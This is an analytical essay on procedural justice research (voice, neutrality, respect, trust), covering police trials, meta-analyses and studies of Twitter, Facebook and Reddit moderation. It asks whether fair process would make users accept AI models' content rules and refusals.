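# Procedural justice and the perceived legitimacy of AI content rules and refusals

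## Fair process, legitimacy and willing compliance: the basic ideas

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an authority reaches a decision and treats the people affected, as distinct from what it decides. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in courts, police encounters and workplaces. Their central finding is that people more readily accept decisions, even those that go against them, when they think the process was fair. Companies that offer AI models now make related decisions in very large numbers, by setting rules on what the models may produce and having the models refuse requests under those rules. Regulators make and enforce rules for the companies. It is an open question whether a finding about judges and police officers applies to either setting.

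Suppose a tenant asks an AI model for a flyer calling on neighbours to block the entrance of a housing office in protest at a rent rise. The model declines, explaining that its provider (the company that trains or offers the model) does not allow help with blocking access to public buildings, and offers to write a flyer for a rally on the pavement instead. The tenant can accept the rally flyer, reword the request until a version gets through, or try another company's model. Nobody will fine the tenant for rewording the request, and switching to another model is easy.

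A refusal like this can arise in several ways. Providers train models on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, and declining certain requests becomes one of the habits that training instils. Many providers also write down principles and use them to produce or grade those examples. Separate filters, usually smaller models, scan requests and answers and can stop an exchange that the main model would have completed. Beyond the single request, a provider can restrict or ban the account. The tenant sees one message and usually cannot tell which mechanism produced it, and the reason in the message is itself generated text, so it may not match the actual cause. (Models also decline when they lack the knowledge to answer, but that involves no rule for anyone to accept.)

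### From control over evidence to standing in a group

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this research in 1975 by analysing who controls what in legal procedures. As MacCoun (2005) explains in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the field, they distinguished decision control, the power to shape the final outcome, from process control, the power to influence what evidence and arguments are presented. Two parties who bargain keep both kinds of control. In mediation, they give up some process control but keep decision control. In an adversarial trial, they give decision control to a judge but keep process control over their own case. In an inquisitorial trial, they give up both.

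Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and ways of settling them, described without words such as "lawyer" and "judge". A strong majority judged the adversarial procedure fairest. Later studies found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, so familiarity does not seem to explain it. People will apparently give up control over the decision if they can still make their case. The tenant has no decision control over the flyer, and has process control only to the extent that adding context can change the model's answer.

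LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker, argued in *Procedure* that a democracy cannot identify acceptable procedures without considering how participants see them, even if a lawyer could judge those procedures on their merits.

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a longer list of tests for a fair procedure. It should treat people alike across cases and over time (consistency), keep out favouritism (bias suppression), reach decisions of good quality (accuracy), allow for the correction of mistakes (correctability), involve those affected (representation), and meet general moral standards (ethicality). Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, published in 1988, pointed out how little this list overlaps with Thibaut and Walker's scheme: only representation appears in both. The psychologist Tom Tyler then put the two together in a telephone survey of 1,575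 Chicago residents, 652 of whom had had substantial dealings with the police or courts in the past year. Seven things independently shaped whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly:

- whether the authorities were trying to be fair
- their honesty
- their ethical conduct
- the chance to be represented
- the quality of the decision
- the chance to correct errors
- the absence of bias

The weight of each item on the list varied with the situation but not with the kind of person. Weights measured in traffic stops and courtrooms may therefore not hold in conversations with an AI, which is a concern for anyone who wants to apply the list there.

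Two books then gave the field its present shape. In a 1988 book on the social psychology of procedural justice, Lind and Tyler shifted the explanation of why fair procedures matter to people from control over outcomes to people's relationship with the group behind the authority. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler turned from satisfaction to obedience and asked whether people follow the law mainly because they fear penalties or because they think the authorities have a right to their compliance.

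### Four elements of fair treatment

Current work usually reduces the longer lists to four elements. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, place voice and neutrality under fair decision-making, and respect and trust under fair treatment of the person.

Voice is the chance to give one's side before a decision or rule is settled. A head teacher gives a pupil voice by hearing their account of a fight before deciding on a suspension, but not by listening after the letter has gone out. Neutrality means visibly applying the same rule to like cases, as when a parking warden tickets the mayor's car along with the others on the street. Respect covers politeness and regard for people's rights. A benefits clerk can show both while turning down a claim, by being courteous and explaining how to challenge the result. The last element, trustworthy motives, is about what people believe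 the decision-maker is trying to do. A patient who asks for antibiotics and is told they will not cure a virus may accept this from a doctor who seems to care, but resent it from one who seems to be saving the clinic money.

Tyler and Mentovich treat explanations as part of both transparent decision-making and honest dealing with the person, rather than giving them their own heading in this scheme. The reason given for the flyer refusal therefore bears on both.

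A process can meet one element of fairness and fail another. A model could courteously decline to write the tenant's flyer, then write the same kind of flyer for the other side of the rent dispute. The tenant can judge the model's courtesy from a single conversation, but would have to compare it with other people's conversations to judge the model's neutrality.

### The chain from treatment to compliance

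The theory links fair treatment to behaviour in two steps. First, people who think an authority has treated them fairly come to believe that it has the right to make and enforce the rule. This belief is called perceived legitimacy, and Tyler and Mentovich, following the sociologist Max Weber, give it two parts: a felt obligation to obey, and trust and confidence in the authority. Then, people who hold the belief comply voluntarily, which means they follow the rule because they accept it, even when nobody is watching. In the flyer case, voluntary compliance would mean that the tenant drops the blockade flyer despite expecting that a reworded request would succeed.

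Tyler's main evidence came from a second round of the Chicago survey, which questioned 804 of the original respondents a year later. Views of the police and courts in the first round predicted compliance in the second better than early compliance predicted later views, as one would expect if views of fairness came before compliance. Compliance was self-reported, which limits the evidence. In the first round, all 1,575 respondents said they had never taken inexpensive items from a shop without paying, and Tyler had to stretch the "never" end of the scale to get any variation.

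Researchers have disputed whether perceived fairness produces legitimacy or the reverse. MacCoun recounts that the political scientist James Gibson found, in a 1987 national survey, a correlation of .42 between perceived fairness and legitimacy and one of .15 between legitimacy and acceptance of decisions, but a negligible .05 between fairness and acceptance. Gibson concluded that legitimacy comes first and influences how fair the procedures look. Tyler and a co-author replied that if fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the correlation between fairness and acceptance should be the product of the other two, .42 × .15, or about .06, which is close to the observed .05. The data are therefore compatible with Tyler's order, but they do not rule out Gibson's. MacCoun thinks causation almost surely runs both ways. If so, people who already distrust a provider may see even its careful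 procedures as unfair.

Acceptance is also easier to change than conduct. MacCoun cites a 2002 survey of Californians by Tyler and Yuen Huo, which reports standardised coefficients. These show how many standard deviations the result changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others are held constant. For accepting an authority's decision, the coefficients were .46 for trust, .32 for fair treatment and .09 for the fairness of the outcome. For a direct measure of compliance, they were .12, .06 and .07. Tyler and Huo argued that this was because fear of force can also produce compliance. They may be right, but the evidence for the last step, to actual compliance, is still much weaker than the evidence for the earlier steps. Surveys like this also cannot establish causation, which is why field trials with police, and criticisms of those trials, matter so much.

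### Two rival reasons to comply

Deterrence is the obvious alternative to gaining compliance through fair process and legitimacy. It discourages rule-breaking through the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. Tyler and Mentovich object that it needs constant surveillance, that people often return to their old behaviour once the authority has left, and that threats can weaken people's existing willingness to comply. They grant that deterrence works where monitoring is easy, as with smoke detectors on aircraft. Monitoring a hosted AI model seems similarly easy, since the provider can scan every message and use a filter to block answers without anyone's consent. But the provider cannot monitor users who leave for another model, and detection is harder when a reworded request looks innocent.

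The other rival explanation is that people may go along with a decision because they got what they wanted, which researchers measure as outcome favourability. No authority can rely on this for long. *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience* gives the examples of judges, who must find some defendants guilty, and police officers, who must often issue citations.

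There is good evidence that process matters apart from the result. MacCoun describes a study of litigants whom courts in nine American states sent to non-binding arbitration. They could accept the award or insist on a trial. Their decision to accept was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (.47) than with the size of the award (.20). The litigants were making a real choice with money at stake, so this is stronger evidence than attitudes reported on a questionnaire.

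Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework*, reviewed 45 studies and found that fair procedure typically has a larger effect when the outcome is bad. This seems encouraging for the design of refusals, which are nearly always bad outcomes for the person asking. However, Linda Skitka found that people attend less to process when they hold a strong moral conviction about the right result. In one of her studies, such convictions predicted acceptance of Supreme Court or legislative decisions better than procedural fairness did. In the flyer example, a tenant who thinks the rent rise is plainly unjust may not care how politely or evenly the model declines.

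### Why process should matter at all

Thibaut and Walker's own explanation was instrumental. They argued that people value fair procedures because such procedures tend to get them better outcomes. Someone who must give up the final say will at least want to influence what the decision-maker hears. On this view, the tenant should care about voice to the extent that explaining the protest might get the flyer written, now or next time.

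In Lind and Tyler's group-value model, people draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to, and they judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them. According to Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), people see a procedure as fair when it conveys that they are full members of the group. Politeness therefore matters even when it doesn't change the outcome. The model also makes the testable prediction that treatment by an outsider matters less.

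Tyler and Mentovich describe an experiment in which an experimenter wearing either a Berkeley or a Stanford sweater treated students at the University of California, Berkeley, disrespectfully. The students' self-esteem fell only when the experimenter wore the Berkeley sweater.

Results from a workplace survey are more mixed. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996), in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*, analysed 221 employees' accounts of conflicts with supervisors of a different ethnic background. Among employees who identified strongly with the organisation, treatment predicted acceptance of the supervisor's decision better than outcome favourability did (.54 against .26). Among those who identified weakly, outcome favourability was the better predictor (.42 against .32). For acceptance of decisions, the increase in the weight of outcomes was statistically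 significant, but the decrease in the weight of treatment was not. This suggests that people with little attachment to an organisation care more about what they get but still care about how it treats them, although the survey's response rate was only 29 per cent.

The two explanations can both be true. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* tested them on Salvadorans judging their government and a procedure for redress, and found that trust, neutrality and standing affected perceived fairness through both kinds of concern. Timing also seems to matter. In a 1999 study that MacCoun cites, people choosing a procedure in advance wanted the one that would serve their interests, but once they knew the result, they judged the procedure by how it had treated them. So a provider that asks users what a fair refusal looks like may get different answers before and after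 refusing them.

The group-value model suggests that fair process would have a weak effect for AI users, because a user and a provider share no obvious group and it is unclear whether a model's courtesy can signal anyone's standing. Fairness heuristic theory, which Allan Lind later developed with Kees van den Bos, holds that people use process as a clue when they are unsure of an authority's motives. In their experiments, voice mattered most when participants did not know whether the authority was trustworthy. Many users are in that position with an AI provider, so this theory suggests a stronger effect. Theory alone does not settle which prediction is right, and the nearest evidence from online rules, such as a survey of Twitter users, concerns companies and human posts.

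### Believing an authority legitimate, and its being so

So far, this section has treated legitimacy as a matter of what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this descriptive sense, which goes back to Weber, from a normative sense, in which an authority is legitimate only if its power meets some standard of justification. Philosophers disagree about the standard, and candidates include consent, democratic approval and service to the people governed. Some also object to such a sharp distinction. The political theorist David Beetham held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than people believing it is legitimate.

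The gap matters because fair treatment can strengthen the belief without improving the decision. MacCoun describes a settlement conference where lawyers agreed on terms with no clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, called her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story, then accepted the settlement. On the usual survey measures, she might well have reported that she had a voice and was treated with respect, although the lawyers had set the terms before she spoke.

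Tyler has said that his psychological model does not address whether people ought to defer to legal authorities. MacCoun thinks researchers can still address the problem without agreeing on what justice requires, by checking whether people's beliefs about a procedure match how it works. For the flyer, researchers could measure how often added context changes a model's refusal and compare that with how often users think it does.

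## How well the original finding holds up

The theory that fair treatment produces willing compliance combines three claims, which are easy to run together:

- A fairer process improves people's opinion of the authority, including its perceived legitimacy.
- People with a better opinion of the authority comply more.
- An authority that makes its process fairer will get more compliance.

A survey can show whether opinions and compliance are correlated. Testing whether a change of process affects either one requires changing the process for some people and not for others, preferably at random. The claim that a fairer process increases compliance matters most to a provider deciding whether to rewrite its refusals, but it has the least evidence.

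### What surveys find

Tyler's panel covered only Chicago. Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 64 studies, with 95 separate samples and 112,313 participants. They also looked separately at longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time.

| Correlation between | All studies | Longitudinal studies only |
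|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | .47 (86 samples) | .37 (7 samples) |
| Legitimacy and compliance | .14 (55 samples) | .23 (7 samples) |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | .10 (56 samples) | .06 (8 samples) |

Perceived fairness and legitimacy share about 22 per cent of their variation, as measured by the squared correlation. Legitimacy and compliance share about 2 per cent, and perceived fairness and compliance about 1 per cent. So people who think the police are fair tend to think them legitimate too, but neither opinion strongly predicts whether they obey the law. The true links with compliance could be somewhat stronger, because most studies relied on people's own reports of their offences or intentions, and random errors in such reports weaken correlations.

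Walters and Bolger then split the link between fairness and compliance into an indirect path through legitimacy and a direct path. In the longitudinal samples, the coefficient for the direct path was −.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. This fits Tyler's theory that fair treatment works through legitimacy. But the indirect path was also small, since its two steps were .32 and .22, which multiply to about .07. Even if both steps are causal, raising perceived fairness by one standard deviation would raise compliance by only about .07 standard deviations.

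The correlations behind these averages also vary widely between samples. Among 337 American adults in one study, fairness and legitimacy correlated at .77, but neither correlated with compliance above .05. Among 103 Slovenian prison inmates, fairness correlated with compliance at .38 but did not correlate with legitimacy. The links from fairness to legitimacy and from legitimacy to compliance were both stronger in studies that asked only about the police than in studies that also covered courts, prisons or other authorities. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the police figures to a very different kind of authority.

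### Why a correlation can mislead

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that research had not shown that fair treatment by police makes people more willing to obey the law. *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner and colleagues, 2019) identifies reverse causation as the core of the objection. People who already see the police as legitimate may judge their conduct more kindly, and people who break the law may come to think worse of the police.

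Breaking the law can make people see the police as less fair, and this alone can produce a correlation between perceived fairness and compliance. Suppose the police treat 200 drivers identically, of whom 100 keep to the speed limit and 100 regularly break it. The speeders resent being stopped, so only 50 of them call the police fair, compared with 70 of the law-abiding drivers. Of the 120 drivers who call the police fair, 70 (58 per cent) keep to the limit, compared with 30 of the 80 (38 per cent) who call them unfair. The correlation is .20, twice Walters and Bolger's pooled figure for fairness and compliance, even though fair treatment has not changed anyone's driving.

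The questionnaire can also create a correlation by itself, a problem known as shared-survey bias. Suppose now that all 200 drivers drive equally well and get the same treatment, but half of them tend to give agreeable answers. In the agreeable half, 80 call the police fair and 80 say they keep to the limit. In the other half, 40 give each answer. Within each half, the two answers are unrelated. When the researcher combines the halves, 67 per cent of those who call the police fair say they keep to the limit (80 of 120), against 50 per cent of the rest (40 of 80). The resulting correlation of .17 comes entirely from some drivers' tendency to give agreeable answers.

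Tyler asked about fairness one year and compliance the next, which helps address reverse causation. It does less to reduce shared-survey bias, because someone who gives agreeable answers in the first round will probably do so in the second. Some researchers therefore compare each person's answers with that person's own long-run average. If fair treatment builds legitimacy, a person who rates the police as fairer than usual in one interview should rate them as more legitimate than usual in the next.

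In *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020) analysed seven waves of interviews with 1,354 young offenders. A person's view of police fairness rarely predicted their later view of police legitimacy, and their view of legitimacy did not predict their later view of fairness either. Most of the association between the two came from stable differences between people, because some thought well of the police throughout and others did not. *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* reports a similar result from three survey waves with 617 people, most of them living in high-crime parts of Baltimore. Earlier views of fairness had little influence on people's later sense of obligation to obey, and there was some evidence that this sense of obligation influenced later views of fairness.

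These results count against the theory, but they don't refute it. Both samples come from people or places with unusually heavy police attention. The method also detects only effects that last from one interview to the next, so it would miss shorter changes of opinion. In later work, Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith found that the strength of the link within a person varies widely, and that it was at least twice the average for 11 per cent of participants. Fair treatment may affect some people a good deal and many hardly at all.

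In a 2017 reply to Nagin and Telep, Tyler argued that they had focused too narrowly on policing, and that research in other settings, such as workplaces, supports the causal claims. This seems right for perceived fairness, since experiments like those of Lind and van den Bos show that giving people a voice changes how they judge a procedure. It is less convincing for obedience to law, because accepting a manager's decision differs from obeying a speed limit on an empty road. Tyler also assumes that results carry over from one kind of authority to another, as anyone applying police research to AI refusals must.

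Thacher sides with the critics in *The limits of procedural justice*. He finds convincing evidence that perceived fairness and legitimacy are correlated, but little convincing evidence that efforts to make policing fairer will substantially improve cooperation. He adds that even tactics that win compliance need moral and legal scrutiny.

Researchers can get around the causal problem with vignette experiments, in which they show people a description of a police encounter and randomly vary the officer's behaviour. *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026) notes that such studies are increasingly common around the world but have important limitations. An obvious one is that participants only imagine the encounter, so researchers can't observe whether they obey the law. Trials with real police are the best place to look for evidence about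 conduct.

### Changing what officers say

The best-known trial took place at roadside breath tests in Queensland, Australia (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, 2013, *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*). The researchers randomly assigned two kinds of stop. In the ordinary stop, the officer told the driver how to blow into the breathalyser and said little else, which took about 20 seconds. In the other, the officer followed a script based on the four elements of fair treatment and told the driver, for instance, how many people die on the roads. The scripted stop lasted about a minute and a half, according to the University of Queensland.

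Drivers who got the script thought better of the police, but the differences were small. *Procedural Justice, Encounters and Citizen Perceptions of Police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports them as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 moderate. The script raised satisfaction by 0.18 and compliance by 0.07. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen driver from the scripted stops would be more satisfied than one from the ordinary stops about 55 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. For compliance, the figure is 52. Compliance was self-reported in a questionnaire, since drivers had to take the breath test either way.

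Few drivers returned the questionnaire, and those who did may not have been typical. The script also made the stop about four times as long. One of the researchers, Sarah Bennett, said quality, not length, made the difference, but the trial had no group that got a longer stop without the fairness script, so it cannot separate the two. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's service for rating such programmes, classes the Queensland approach as "Promising", which means it may achieve its aims.

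*Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) reports an attempt to repeat the trial with Police Scotland during a road safety campaign in December 2013. Officers delivered key messages about procedural justice at routine vehicle stops and handed out a leaflet afterwards. Drivers who got this treatment rated their stops as less fair than other drivers did, and they were less satisfied. The Scottish trial found no statistically significant effect on general trust in the police or on police legitimacy.

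In a follow-up study, *Where did it all go wrong?* (2016), MacQueen and Bradford attributed the result partly to a failure to carry out the intervention as intended. In a presentation, *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, they also cite police culture, problems with organisational justice (how fairly officers think their own force treats them), and Scottish drivers' already fairly high opinion of the police, which left little room for improvement. They concluded that it is hard to separate an intervention from the organisation that delivers it. An officer who feels badly treated at work may not be a persuasive messenger for fairness. An AI model would at least deliver a script consistently, but the script itself could still be poor.

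Scotland also shows why survey evidence needs trials beside it. Walters and Bolger's collection includes a sample of 816 Scottish drivers in which perceived fairness and legitimacy correlated at .64. That figure alone might have led someone to expect a fairness script to do well. The correlation may still reflect something causal, because the intervention did not raise perceived fairness. Posch took this more favourable view in a doctoral thesis that used the Scottish trial and several online experiments, and concluded that procedural justice is central to how contact with the police affects legitimacy. However, such analyses assume that no unmeasured trait affects both perceived fairness and legitimacy. This is a strong assumption, because the researchers assigned the type of stop at random but could not assign how fair each driver thought it was.

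A review that pooled trials and other evaluations gives a better idea of the typical result. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises the review, which covered 28 studies with 40 evaluations of police interventions that used at least one principle of procedural justice. The odds ratios, where 1 means no effect, were 1.47 for perceived fairness, 1.75 for satisfaction and confidence, and 1.62 for compliance and cooperation. An odds ratio of 1.62 means that if 50 people in 100 complied or cooperated after ordinary treatment, about 62 would do so after the fairer kind.

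That is a much larger effect on conduct than Queensland's, but the category includes both obeying the law and helping the police. Someone may report a burglary and still drive too fast. Walters and Bolger criticised an earlier version of the review for combining the two. The odds ratio for legitimacy was 1.58, which was not statistically significant. Since this is higher than the figure for perceived fairness, the lack of significance seems to come from having too few evaluations (seven) with too little precision. The review leaves the effect on legitimacy uncertain and does not show that it is zero.

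### Training the officers

A police force can also train its officers in the principles of procedural justice and let them decide what to say. In 2020 George Wood, Tom Tyler and Andrew Papachristos reported that such training in Chicago had greatly reduced complaints against officers and officers' use of force. The department had trained officers in groups, in random order, so those who had finished could be compared with those still waiting.

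The analysis mistakenly did not allow for differences in the size of the groups, which ranged from 3 to 575 officers in the data that researchers later re-analysed. A group of 575 will attract more complaints than a group of three however well its members behave. The original team corrected the error with the economists Jonathan Roth and Pedro Sant'Anna. *Revised findings for "Procedural justice training reduces police use of force"* (Wood, Tyler and colleagues, 2021) reported only suggestive evidence of a fall in the use of force and no statistically significant fall in complaints.

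Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, then applied a more precise method to 72 months of records on 5,537 officers. They estimated that training cut complaints by 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from a 13 per cent fall to a 4 per cent rise. They also estimated an 18 per cent fall in the use of force, with an interval from a 32 per cent fall to a 3 per cent fall. Complaints are rare, at about one per officer every 19 months, which helps to explain why so much uncertainty remains even with data on thousands of officers.

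The finding on force is less certain than its interval suggests. Some officers may have volunteered for training before their assigned date, particularly towards the end, which would make the order of training less random. When Roth and Sant'Anna left out officers trained in the final year, the estimated fall in force shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The result on complaints has a similar weakness, according to a more recent re-analysis by Lyu and Wang (2026), *Optimizing precision in stepped-wedge designs via machine learning and quadratic inference functions*. Their simplest estimate showed a fall in complaints, but it disappeared once they adjusted for differences between officers before the training, when the trained officers already had a record of using less force.

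Even a clean result from Chicago would have shown only how officers behave, not whether the people they dealt with became more law-abiding. A trial in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, reported in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022), comes closer because it tracked the effects of training on the street. The trial randomly divided 120 high-crime street segments between two groups of officers, 28 officers in all. One group had five days of training in the same four elements and was told to build trust as well as reduce crime. The other had half a day on patrol tactics and data collection and was told to reduce crime.

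The training did change how officers behaved. Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions with the public. The trained officers scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on procedural justice overall and 0.51 lower on disrespect. They also made over 60 per cent fewer arrests.

In surveys of residents before and after, views of procedural justice and of police legitimacy changed about equally in the two sets of streets, with differences of around a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. But residents of the streets with trained officers became less likely than the others to say that police harassed people (a difference of 0.47) or used too much force (0.34). Weisburd and colleagues suggest that legitimacy may not have moved because officers without the training still answered emergency calls on the same streets.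 The trained officers accounted for only 49 to 61 per cent of police time there. That should have weakened the effect on perceived harassment too, yet that effect was clearly visible. Perhaps residents notice when police stop behaving badly more readily than they notice courtesy, especially courtesy to other people.

Recorded crime fell by 14 per cent relative to the comparison streets during the trial. This is the best evidence from any of these trials that a fairer process can change what the public does. However, calls from the public reporting crime did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and neither did recorded crime after the trial. The fall might also have occurred because officers who make fewer arrests write fewer crime reports, although it was larger than average in Cambridge, where arrests were rare in both groups. If the fall was real, Tyler's theory probably does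 not explain it, because legitimacy had not risen. Weisburd and colleagues accept that their findings do not support the theory's full chain from fair treatment through legitimacy to compliance.

Reviewers of the wider literature have become only slightly more optimistic. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), Nagin and Telep stood by their earlier conclusion about crime, but noted encouraging evidence that training changes officers' attitudes and that community policing with elements of procedural justice improves opinions of the police. They now argue that fair treatment is worthwhile for its own sake and that its advocates should promise less about compliance. In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (2025), the American Institutes for Research reviewed ways to reduce police use of force and described the data supporting specific policies or programmes as scant.

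### Grading the three claims

The evidence that fair process improves perceptions is moderate. It is reasonably good for people's opinion of the encounter itself, which improved in most evaluations, though the Scottish results show that a poorly delivered attempt can do harm. There is only weak evidence that one fair encounter, or a training course for officers, makes the authority seem more legitimate.

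**There is strong evidence that people who see procedures as fair comply more, but the link is small.** It appears across dozens of samples and many countries. It is unclear how much of the link is causal, and studies that compare people with themselves suggest that a good part of it reflects stable differences between people.

**The evidence that changing the process changes behaviour is weak.** The most direct evidence is a very small effect on Queensland drivers' self-reports, a pooled figure that mixes compliance with cooperation, and a fall in recorded crime in three cities that legitimacy does not seem to explain. None of the trials described here observed whether individuals obeyed a rule they could have broken without being caught, as the tenant could by rewording the request to get the blockade flyer.

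## What studies of social media moderation found

Social media companies log what people post after a sanction, a kind of record the police trials lacked, so researchers can check whether someone who felt fairly treated went on to break the rules again. Social media moderation is also the closest tested case to an AI model's refusals. A private company writes the rules and enforces them on a vast number of people, largely by software, and the person affected seldom deals with a human. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) cites a Facebook report of 31.5 million removals for hate speech, where machine learning had flagged 97.6 per cent of the content.

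They also say the theory might fail online because a company lacks the standing of a state, and its users may not feel that they and the company belong to the same group, as the group-value model requires.

### Twitter users who had broken a rule

Katsaros and colleagues ran their test with Twitter (now X). The company invited 186,405 users to take a survey. In the previous 30 days, it had caught each of them breaking its rules on hateful conduct, abuse or the promotion of suicide and self-harm, and had made them acknowledge the violation and delete the tweet before they could use the site again. Of these, 10,487 began the survey and 6,385 finished it. The researchers matched the answers to Twitter's records of violations in the six months before the survey and the 90 days after it. In those 90 days, 22 per cent of the respondents broke a rule again.

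Few of these users described themselves as trolls. About a third said they had thought the tweet was appropriate, 18.5 per cent said they were defending themselves or someone else, and only 1.6 per cent said they had wanted to hurt someone. A quarter thought Twitter had no rules on behaviour or weren't sure, although it had just enforced one against them, and fair treatment can do little to make people follow a rule they don't know exists.

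The survey asked whether the removal process was fair. Seven further questions covered elements of fair process, such as whether Twitter had explained its decision, treated the user with respect and considered their point of view, and another asked whether the user agreed with the decision. Katsaros and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, which estimates a chain of relationships together. The process elements predicted overall fairness with a standardised coefficient of 0.52, compared with 0.35 for agreement with the decision.

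The link from overall fairness to reoffending was much weaker, at −0.05 in the article's text and −0.07 in its diagram of the model. Past violations predicted reoffending better, at 0.13. The model explains 64 per cent of the variation in perceived fairness but only 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending.

In a separate regression in the article's appendix, each extra point on the five-point scale of process elements was associated with a 2.8 percentage point lower chance of reoffending. If 22 users in 100 would otherwise break a rule again, about 19 would do so after treatment they rated one point fairer. The link is about as weak as the one Walters and Bolger found for offline authorities. If fairer treatment causes the difference, three users in 100 could still be a lot of people at Twitter's scale.

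The 0.52 and 0.35 describe what predicts perceived fairness, not what predicts reoffending, although Katsaros and colleagues present them as strong support for their hypothesis that fairness predicts reoffending better than agreement does. The regression is better evidence for the hypothesis. Its coefficient is −0.07 for the process elements and 0.02 for agreement, which is not statistically significant. The process elements therefore predicted reoffending among these users better than agreement did, although neither predicted much.

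Among the seven elements, respect had the strongest correlation with overall fairness (.64) and with reoffending (−.09), and the opportunity to give one's point of view had the weakest (.42 and −.03). The result for respect surprised the researchers because nobody at Twitter had spoken to these users. They suggest that the silence may have felt disrespectful. Answers to "Twitter treated me with respect" may also only reflect how annoyed someone was. All seven correlations with overall fairness come from a single questionnaire, so they are open to shared-survey bias. The link to reoffending avoids this bias because the data on behaviour come from Twitter's own records, which is an improvement on Tyler's Chicago survey.

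Only 5.6 per cent of the people who saw the invitation started the survey, and it is hard to tell how this biased the results. The angriest users may have been the most likely to respond, or they may have wanted nothing more to do with Twitter. Users who felt unfairly treated and quit the site would have no further violations and would count as successes, which could hide part of any effect of unfair treatment.

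The design is also correlational. Someone who thinks Twitter shouldn't police speech may both call the process unfair and keep posting as before. Users who cared more about free speech reoffended slightly more (0.04), and those who cared more about safety reoffended less (−0.08). The coefficient for fairness was still −0.06 with both attitudes in the model, so they don't account for it, but other attitudes might.

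Twitter funded much of the work, and two of the researchers advised the company part-time under contract. The data are not public, so outsiders cannot re-run the analysis in the way that exposed the error in the Chicago police study.

### Explaining removals and posting the rules

Tyler, Katsaros and others had earlier worked with Facebook on a study, published in 2021, that included a randomised experiment. *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals* summarises the results. It was produced by the Social Media Governance Initiative (SMGI) at Yale Law School, which Katsaros directs. As on Twitter, users who felt more fairly treated during a removal were less likely to break the rules again, and this held across different kinds of violation, such as nudity and harassment. In the experiment, Facebook sent a randomly chosen group of recent rule-breakers educational material about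 its rules in the week after the removal. SMGI describes the effect on rule-following as "small but significant" and reports a significant fall in appeals.

Random assignment makes it safe to conclude that the material caused the change, but it is less clear that fairness played a part. Facebook had removed both groups' posts in the same way, and the treated group got neither more careful decisions nor a better chance to object. The material taught people the rules and stressed that the procedures were fair, so it could have worked by informing them, reassuring them, or both.

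SMGI gives the example of parents who post a picture of their unclothed child running through a sprinkler, and says that most happily comply once they are told that the rule against such pictures exists to protect children from predators. That seems plausible, but these parents may comply mainly because they have learned something about predators, without changing their view of Facebook's right to make rules.

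The same question applies to the research on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run thousands of separate communities. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, used 32 million posts to study how users behaved after receiving explanations for removals. Users who received an explanation had fewer posts removed later. According to SMGI, the researchers estimated that explaining every removal could cut the likelihood of later removals by 20 per cent. Explanations in full comments were associated with fewer later removals than short tags were, and it made no difference whether a bot or a human posted them. The finding about bots is encouraging for automated explanations of AI refusals.

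However, the moderators chose which removals to explain. If they mainly gave explanations to newcomers who seemed to mean well, and silently deleted the posts of people they regarded as hopeless, the users who received explanations would behave better afterwards even if nobody read the explanations. The 20 per cent estimate assumes that the statistical controls have removed this kind of difference between the two groups.

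In a companion survey, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) found that Reddit users who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to see the removal of their post as fair and to post again. According to the University of Florida, a newer Reddit study found that removals improved users' later posts, more so when they came with an explanation or guidelines. Users also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed.

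J. Nathan Matias's *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation through Social Norms* (2019) tested whether displaying a community's rules made newcomers more likely to follow them. Matias worked with the moderators of r/science, a Reddit community with 13 million subscribers, and randomly chose which discussions carried a notice at the top. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice listed what moderators would remove, including jokes, abuse and medical advice, and added that "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion". The notice raised a first-time commenter's chance of complying with the rules by about eight percentage points, from 52.5 per cent to roughly 61 per cent.

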